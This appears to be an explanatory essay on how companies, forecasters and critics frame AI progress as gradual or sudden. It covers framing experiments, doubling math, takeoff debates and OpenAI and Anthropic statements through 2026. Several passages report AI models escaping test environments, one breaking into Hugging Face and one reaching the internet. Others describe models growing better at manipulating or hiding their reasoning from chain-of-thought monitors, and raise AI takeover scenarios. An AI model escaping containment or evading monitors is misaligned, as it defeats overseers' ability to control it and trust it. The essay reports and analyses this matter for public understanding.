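# Gradualist and discontinuous framing of AI progress: what companies, consultancies and governments say, and how it affects the perception of risk

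## What it means to call AI progress gradual or sudden

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so fast since the early 2020s that companies, consultancies and governments all publish forecasts of where it is going. Most of these forecasts frame AI progress as either gradual or discontinuous. Gradualist framing describes it as a series of steps that people and institutions can adapt to as each one comes, the way they adapted to electricity or the internet. Discontinuous framing describes it as a jump after which earlier experience is a poor guide.

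Describing AI progress as gradual or sudden seems to affect support for safety measures, meaning rules or practices that aim to reduce harm from AI, such as testing, audits, reporting duties and pauses. Someone who expects an abrupt change within two years has a much more obvious reason to support a pause than someone who expects decades of adjustment. But this is a guess about psychology, and it is hard to test because "gradual" and "sudden" each combine several claims, and because people who use these words often disagree about the facts as well as how to present them.

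### Two kinds of framing

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, or how to present the same facts, in a way that can change how people judge the subject. Researchers usually treat these two kinds of choice separately.

Equivalence framing means presenting the same facts in different ways. In a classic demonstration from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody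 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Emphasis framing draws attention to different aspects of a subject. In the standard account, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, framing means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it and what to do about it. In a 2007 review, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman cited a survey about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question opened with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it opened with the risk of violence.

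Anyone who answers the two versions of the disease problem differently has made a mistake. Answering the two versions of the rally question differently may be sensible, since violence is a real consideration and the wording brought it to mind. Most talk about AI either resembles the rally question or isn't a matter of framing at all. For example, a speaker who expects human-level AI in 2027 and one who expects it in 2060 are making different predictions, and a listener who worries more about the earlier date is responding to information.

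### Survey experiments and effect size

Researchers usually measure these effects with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read different messages, ask everyone the same questions afterwards, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry about AI and everything else, so a difference too large to be chance has to come from the messages.

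Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often convert the difference into an effect size called Cohen's d. They take the difference between the two groups' averages and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their support for AI audits from 1 to 7. One group averages 4.8, the other 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that the message had no effect. At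 0.8 the figure is 71%. A small effect is hard to notice in any one person but can still change the result of a close vote.

The experiment measures the effect of the whole message. If one group reads that AI will change a few things slowly by 2060, and another reads that it will change everything overnight in 2027, their answers may well differ, but nobody will be able to tell whether the pace, the extent or the date of the change was responsible. Many survey experiments also measure opinions minutes after a single reading, whereas people outside a survey hear competing messages for years.

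### Shape, speed, size and date

People use "gradual" and "sudden" to make at least four kinds of claim about AI progress. The first is about the shape of the curve, meaning whether each gain follows the trend or there is a jump that the trend gave no reason to expect. The second is about speed, the amount of change in a month or a year. The third is about the size of the final change. The largest changes would come from transformative AI, which is defined as AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether it comes slowly or fast. The fourth is about when the change happens.

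The size, speed and suddenness of a change can vary independently. Electricity transformed manufacturing, but slowly, and no single year stands out. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes how factory owners first replaced the steam boiler with an electric generator and changed nothing else. It took 40 years to work out that portable power let them rearrange the whole building around the assembly line. By contrast, a transcription program that halves its error rate overnight has improved suddenly, but the improvement changes very little.

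Progress can also accelerate while remaining smooth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length had doubled around every 210 days historically and around every 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. A change can be enormous and still arrive smoothly, as the title of Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" suggests.

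The word "gradual" can also refer to different kinds of change. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in AI models from faster social and economic change, which depends on adoption and other bottlenecks. People who agree that models are improving quickly can therefore disagree about whether society and the economy will change quickly too.

### A steady doubling that looks like a sudden arrival

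Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish takes a person 1 hour, and that this length doubles every 4 months. After t months, the length is 2^(t/4) hours.

| Month | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours |
| 15 | 13 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours |
| 28 | 128 hours |
| 29 | about 160 hours, a working month |

Reaching 160 hours takes 7.3 doublings, or about 29 months. At month 15, just past halfway, the system is at 13 hours, which is less than two working days and about 8% of the target. It goes from 80 hours to 160 in the last four months.

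One speaker can say that the system improved by 19% every month from start to finish, with no month out of the ordinary. Another can say that for two years it could not do anything like a month's work, and that a few months later it could. Both are telling the truth. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the data form a straight line. On an ordinary axis they form a long flat stretch and then a wall. An employer who can only use a system that handles a month-long project will experience a switch being thrown. (A climate experiment relies on a similar contrast, showing people either a lake's temperatures or whether the lake froze.)

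The date in this example also depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is 8 months, task length reaches a working month around month 59, though the curve has the same shape and final size. If the doubling time instead starts at its original value and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, task length reaches a working month in month 22, and the formula goes to infinity at month 40. Real progress would stop following the formula before then, but a modest disagreement about whether doubling times are shrinking still leads to a huge disagreement about dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of forecasts based on task length.

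A doubling time of 4 months is close to Greenblatt's figure for 2025, so the example is plausible as a description of test results. It may not describe work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

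### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the argument for a very short takeoff to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, finds a version in Vernor Vinge's science fiction in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it reaches a certain threshold.

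Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, long argued for a fast takeoff, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for a slow one. Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to affect the economy. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly modest change from the brains of other apes produced a species that went to the moon, with no intermediate species that had a less capable space programme. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI developers push for useful abilities at every stage. The labels misled many people, because progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. By Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first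 doubles within a single year, and doubling in four years already means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and security are in much better shape.

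### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the fullest outside case for the gradual view. They expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

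Their argument concerns the delay between a model gaining an ability in a laboratory and that ability changing the world. Narayanan's later version has four stages: models gain abilities, companies build products on them, early users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations, jobs and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and the last takes decades. Better models do little to speed up the later stages, because the limits there lie outside the technology. For example, an AI system might propose a promising drug very quickly, but the clinical trials could still need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

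This argument is strong because it does not depend on AI research stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Measurements also support it. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. But a view that no laboratory result can refute is hard to test except by waiting to see whether the economy changes.

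The argument also seems weaker for risks than for benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A company that uses an AI system for its own research has in a sense deployed it, but without waiting for customers, courts or clinical trials. "AI 2027" predicts that the trouble will begin with this kind of internal use.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. They add in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that they kept "normal" to signal an alternative to treating AI as exceptional.

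### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the opposite story through a dated scenario with two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, says it aims for predictive accuracy and does not mean the scenario as a recommendation.

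The title of *AI 2027* also emphasizes the single most likely year in the forecasts behind it. Those forecasts had a long tail of later dates, so the median year was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to clear up the misunderstanding about the title.

Their case rests mainly on a feedback loop in which AI can increasingly do the research that produces better AI. For a long time this was speculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

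Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what such a doubling would require. Overall capability is the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

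If better AI keeps adding labour on this scale, the gains compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But ten times the labour only doubles the pace, because experiments still need computing power. Much of the forecasters' disagreement is about how much this constraint will slow progress as AI improves.

### Common ground, and the positions in 2026

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. According to the statement, "AI 2027" predicts that progress "will be continuous" but will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. So even the best-known forecast of sudden change does not predict a discontinuous jump. It differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast, how large and how soon the change will be, and on how much the world outside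 the laboratory can slow it.

Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Both groups thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. When they stated this, the dates by which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave it an even chance of arriving had moved back to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

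They also backed many of the same safety measures, including transparency requirements for developers of the most advanced AI, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They wanted governments to watch for companies hiding an intelligence explosion. So a person can hold the gradualist view and support a fair amount of regulation. But these are a few specialists who set out to find agreement, and the wider public may respond differently to either picture. The specialists also did not agree on drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their original essay that interventions based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

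The forecasts changed again after the joint statement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's even-odds date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The METR report then caused a much larger shift. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read it as implying that AI progress was running at 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that rate by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They call for a pause or for substantial pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep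 up. The forecasts use different milestones, but their dates moved two to four years later in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Throughout, they described progress as a smooth curve that automated research bends upwards.

Narayanan's position moved less. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In Narayanan's view, even that would not automatically bring humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence, which are separate dimensions of progress. In a September note responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, Narayanan predicted that handing every well-defined task in most cognitive jobs to AI would not produce a discontinuity, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

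In the same note, Narayanan makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no human bottleneck. He wrote that people could lose control of the process in that case, and that regulators would do better to target the loop than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Lifland and colleagues want companies to stop or slow down well before they reach that point.

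## OpenAI: from "The Gentle Singularity" to "An Alien Mind"

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued publicly that society could adapt to AI step by step. By late 2026, they were asking for limits on how capable AI becomes, though their predictions about AI itself had changed much less.

### Gradual release as a safety plan

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out a strategy of releasing increasingly powerful systems and learning from how each one worked in the world. The company thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, because people would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low.

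But OpenAI expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even after a slow start, and thought AGI might speed up its own development. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, so developers would probably have to slow down together at critical points. It also wanted independent audits before releases and government insight into the largest training runs, and it raised the idea of limiting how fast the computing power used for new models could grow.

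OpenAI put most of this off until later. Scott Alexander, who went on to co-write "AI 2027", made fun of the delay in his post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) by imagining ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since early AI releases might help society prepare for later ones, while burning oil does not help anyone prepare for warming. Still, OpenAI had left itself to decide when the time to act had come.

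By March 2025 the company was also forecasting gradual progress. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it wrote that it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, it argued, developers can only practise for the decisive moment, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI did when it withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

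OpenAI says explicitly that the shape of AI progress should affect how cautious it is. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its history, arguing that its staged release of GPT-2 was already the gradual approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025). OpenAI's 2023 post also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so any change of view happened at least two years before the company announced it.

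*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), disputes OpenAI's logic. It points out that a continuous trend can still lead somewhere terrible. It also accuses OpenAI of doublespeak for calling the transition manageable while expecting it to transform the world within a few years. OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years, so its claims are less contradictory than the response suggests. But the first objection holds, because continuity makes deployment safer only if lessons from one system carry over to the next.

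### "The Gentle Singularity"

In its older sense, the singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict or control what follows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the word for something calmer in "The Gentle Singularity", a post on his personal blog from 10 June 2025. The post opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025), but most of the rest explains why this will feel fairly ordinary.

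"The Gentle Singularity" makes all four kinds of claim about AI progress. On shape, Altman calls progress "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. On speed, he expects the pace to keep rising, and describes the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He writes that progress would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. On dates, he expected systems that can work out new insights to arrive in 2026, robots that do real-world tasks possibly in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s.

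He writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that they are likely to be unlike any earlier time in other very important ways.

The remark about the curve is mathematically correct. Whatever the date, capability that doubles every year will be 32 times higher in five years and was one thirty-second as high five years ago. As evidence that people can cope, Altman says that the AI of 2025 would have sounded incredible in 2020, yet the years between were manageable. But the curve can't show whether people will also cope with the next 32-fold increase.

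His metaphor has a similar gap. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and in standard physics a traveller falling into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing it. The image therefore fits a change that feels normal, but also one that nobody can reverse.

Altman asks nothing specific of governments. His "best path forward" is to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He wants "the world" to start discussing the broad bounds within which people may use AI. He does not mention the audits, training limits or coordinated slowdowns from the 2023 post.

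### The case for the essay

Much of the description has held up. AI systems produced new insights in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Daily life changed far less. In August 2026, Altman admitted that he had expected faster disruption after GPT-4's release in 2023. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* (2026) quotes him as saying that the economy's inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

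In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours rapid growth, read the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade, and its title as suggesting that the change will be big but manageable. Such reassurance could be useful. Someone who expects catastrophe within months might give up, or support a rushed measure that makes things worse. Hearing that the change has begun and that people are coping might help them prepare calmly for the rest.

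This is a plausible guess about readers, but the essay itself is not evidence for it. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the essay calmed anyone or changed their support for safety measures.

### The case against it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thanked Altman for publishing his views and then attacked them passage by passage. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Mowshowitz pointed out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes. If the 2030s count as not "wildly different" because people will still do these things, Altman has promised little more than that people will be alive.

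The more serious objection is to Altman's argument that people will adapt by finding new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answers that earlier tools left humans as the most capable agents, and superintelligence would not. When AI can also do the new jobs better, people may have nothing to adapt to. Some changes also kill people or take away what they need to survive, so they can't adapt afterwards. This objection applies even if Altman is right that progress will be smooth, because it concerns where that progress leads.

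Mowshowitz also found the two-step plan empty because Altman never explains how to solve alignment or who decides what people "collectively" want. He summed up the essay as a promise that everything will be fine, "so don't regulate me". Altman did not write that, and he did mention safety problems and the loss of whole classes of jobs. But the essay gives readers no specific safety measure to support.

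Other critics thought Altman was exaggerating. Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow or "slowish" takeoff camp, but reported that some people on social media accused him of shameless hype. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked why scientists' wages had not doubled or tripled if AI had made them two or three times as productive. Ars Technica read the essay's central thesis as "AI is all upside". Some readers thought the essay made AI sound too powerful and others thought it made powerful AI sound too safe, and its calm description of a huge change invites both complaints.

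Five months later, OpenAI itself discussed how descriptions of AI lead to policies in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" and described two schools of thought. If AI is a normal technology, conventional policy should work, and most uses of current systems need little extra regulation. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, governments will have to coordinate on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI, but typical regulation may not be able to do much. Neither picture led OpenAI to ask for much ordinary regulation, but it wanted leading developers to share safety standards and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

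### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman sounded more worried in New Delhi in February 2026, where he called the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing" and faster than he had anticipated, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). By July he was cheerful again, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and predicting that it would be hugely positive. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

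Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, compared Altman's singularity with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which is an unmistakable break. Altman's begins while people are still in control and life seems normal, so each new AI ability can count as another sign of it, which makes his claim very hard to refute. He also uses "singularity", a word that used to mean the end of predictability, for a period in which people go on planning their businesses.

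Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied that Altman was wrong. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, start from the older sense of the word, which Vernor Vinge set out in 1993, and argue that current models neither improve themselves nor exceed human intelligence:

- A model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start.
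- There is no single ladder of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. AI systems far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because recursive self-improvement can happen from one generation of models to the next, without any model rewriting itself while running. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has begun. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps improve parts of these systems but stress that people still run the process.

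OpenAI's own figures support them on that point. In a September post summarised by Fortune (2026), the company reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. Altman's claim was therefore premature by Vinge's definition.

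The second argument does not settle how dangerous AI is. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable, but he concludes that an AI system can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

### "An Alien Mind"

In *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalls that early results with reasoning models convinced him and a colleague in mid-2023 that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before answering. Three years later, internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at the same speed into recursive self-improvement. He thought the systems of the next few years were likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal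 or larger magnitude", and that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki describes gradual progress, along roughly the same curve as Altman, although the word "jumps" sounds discontinuous. In his account, AI becomes more intelligent over periods of several years as developers train it on larger computers, and new algorithms are mostly discoveries along the way. He calls self-improvement "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". If the next few years bring as large a gain as the last three, the trend will have continued.

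Pachocki differs on whether people can keep up with it. In March 2025, OpenAI argued for deployment on the grounds that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Pachocki explains that this is becoming harder because smarter models work in situations increasingly unlike their training. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of whether the values they taught a model will carry over, so they have to check by watching what it does.

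OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. In training, the company rewards the results of this reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable for three reasons. The models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing out any reasoning.

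This is a specific reason to slow down that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. If capabilities keep improving smoothly while monitoring gets worse, developers will eventually no longer know whether the next model is safe to train. Pachocki thinks that point is near. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

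He hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until developers share safety standards. He wants these standards to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also says OpenAI will unilaterally hold off on further scaling "as needed".

Pachocki does not say in the essay how long "much longer" is, how much slower developers should go, or what result would make OpenAI stop. He also gives a reason to keep training smarter models quickly, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. OpenAI was still directing its research towards self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier, though Pachocki adds that a great acceleration is not necessarily what researchers should collectively choose.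 As is usual in a race, each developer may prefer that everyone slow down but not want to slow down alone.

Mowshowitz, who had strongly criticized Altman's essay, called "An Alien Mind" probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab (*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, 2026). He added that OpenAI still had to act on it.

Within a week, Altman had told staff that the company was open to slower development, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). He then backed pacing in public. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Landymore recounts that OpenAI also paused training that month after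 a model got out of its test environment and reached the internet.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to build something that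 it doubts anyone can stop worldwide, but the emphasis is very different.

### A change of view, audience or speaker?

The table compares the three main documents with *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that Altman and Pachocki (2026) published on 8 June, three months before "An Alien Mind".

| Document | Shape | Speed | Size | Date | Safety measures requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | A continuum | Probably fast in the final stages | World could become "extremely different" | None | Audits, government insight into large training runs, coordinated slowing at critical junctures |
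| "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | "One smooth curve" | Accelerating | Vast, but daily life stays familiar | New insights in 2026, abundance in the 2030s | Solve alignment; discuss broad bounds |
| *Built for broad benefit*, June 2026 | Benefits spread gradually, like electricity | AI research by AI soon sets the pace | A technology that "changes everything" | AI may do much of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Shared standards; an international body able to slow development |
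| *An Alien Mind*, September 2026 | A continuing trend with large jumps | Sustained into self-improvement | Machines smarter than people | The next few years | Voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety standards, international coordination |

The difference in tone partly reflects who is writing. Altman, who runs the company, likes to write about what AI will do for people, while Pachocki, who runs the research, writes about what could go wrong with it. But each has used both tones. Pachocki signed the June plan, which compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and Altman signed the November call for limits.

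Audience also explains some of the difference. The June plan is about medical bills and small businesses, while much of "An Alien Mind" is about training methods and monitoring, and its requests are directed at other developers and governments. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that there had never been a shortage of this attitude inside the company, but "that has not shown enough through comms until this". If so, part of what changed in September was which views reached the public, though we can't tell from one employee's recollection how widely colleagues shared them. Audience doesn't explain everything, since Altman's warning in New Delhi was also public.

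OpenAI's view of safety seems to have changed. In 2025 the company treated continuous progress as a reason to expect that it could learn from each system in time. By September 2026 its chief scientist reported that one of the main tools for doing so was becoming less effective. The company had already promised slowdowns at critical junctures in its 2023 post, so it could say that it was now following its original plan. Its leaders described progress as broadly continuous throughout, but their proposals ranged from a vague call for discussion to a request that the whole industry slow down.

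## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta: similar forecasts, different conclusions

OpenAI's proposals changed between 2025 and 2026, but a different person presented the later ones, so the change is hard to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a simpler case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published four long essays on AI in 2026. In January he described AI progress as a smooth exponential and asked for limited regulation. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

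Leaders at Google DeepMind and Meta share Amodei's rough forecast of how powerful AI will become and when. They disagree with him, and sometimes with each other, about how to respond.

### Amodei's four essays

*The Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January, *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November.

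| Essay | Shape | Speed | Size | Date | Safety measures requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | "A smooth, unyielding increase" | Rising, as AI writes code for the next AI | Millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel laureate | Possibly 1–2 years, very probably within a few | Voluntary steps by companies, limited laws |
| June | Exponential | Much faster than legislation | Comparable to nuclear weapons or the industrial revolution | A year or two, if the trend continues | Mandatory outside tests, government power to block releases |
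| September | An existing trend that has sped up | "Drastically faster" since about the summer | Great medical and economic gains, possibly catastrophic damage | 6–12 months until AI agents could take over the internet | Embedded evaluators, then coordinated pacing |
| November | Self-improvement as a spectrum | "Everything is happening faster" | AI passing people "in domain after domain" | AI may soon build its successors without people | Five principles for legislation, including a speed limit |

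In January, Amodei based his forecast on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He saw steady improvement, although public opinion swings between the belief that AI has hit a wall and excitement about some breakthrough. If the improvement continued, he expected AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He thought progress would probably be even faster than that, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models.

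He calls the result "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks, and its developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To illustrate the risks, he asks readers to imagine advising a government about a country of 50 million such geniuses that will "materialize" around 2027. The country might be hostile, or it might obey a terrorist or a dictator. Even if it were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work.

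Amodei forecasts smooth progress, with weaker systems coming first, but illustrates it with a country that materializes suddenly. He says openly that the image is meant to "jolt people awake", but it leaves out the intermediate systems, which OpenAI was counting on learning from.

Despite this alarming picture, Amodei's requests were modest. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because he thought that rules for a fast-changing technology often backfire and that the people who doubt the risks might be right. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Amodei also argued that sensational warnings and extreme demands in 2023 and 2024 had produced a backlash and polarised the issue. He offered this claim about how framing affects policy as an impression, without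 citing measurements. He accepted that better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" might make much stronger action necessary.

### From transparency to pacing

By June, Amodei thought this evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do in cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps risks from AI systems acting on their own.

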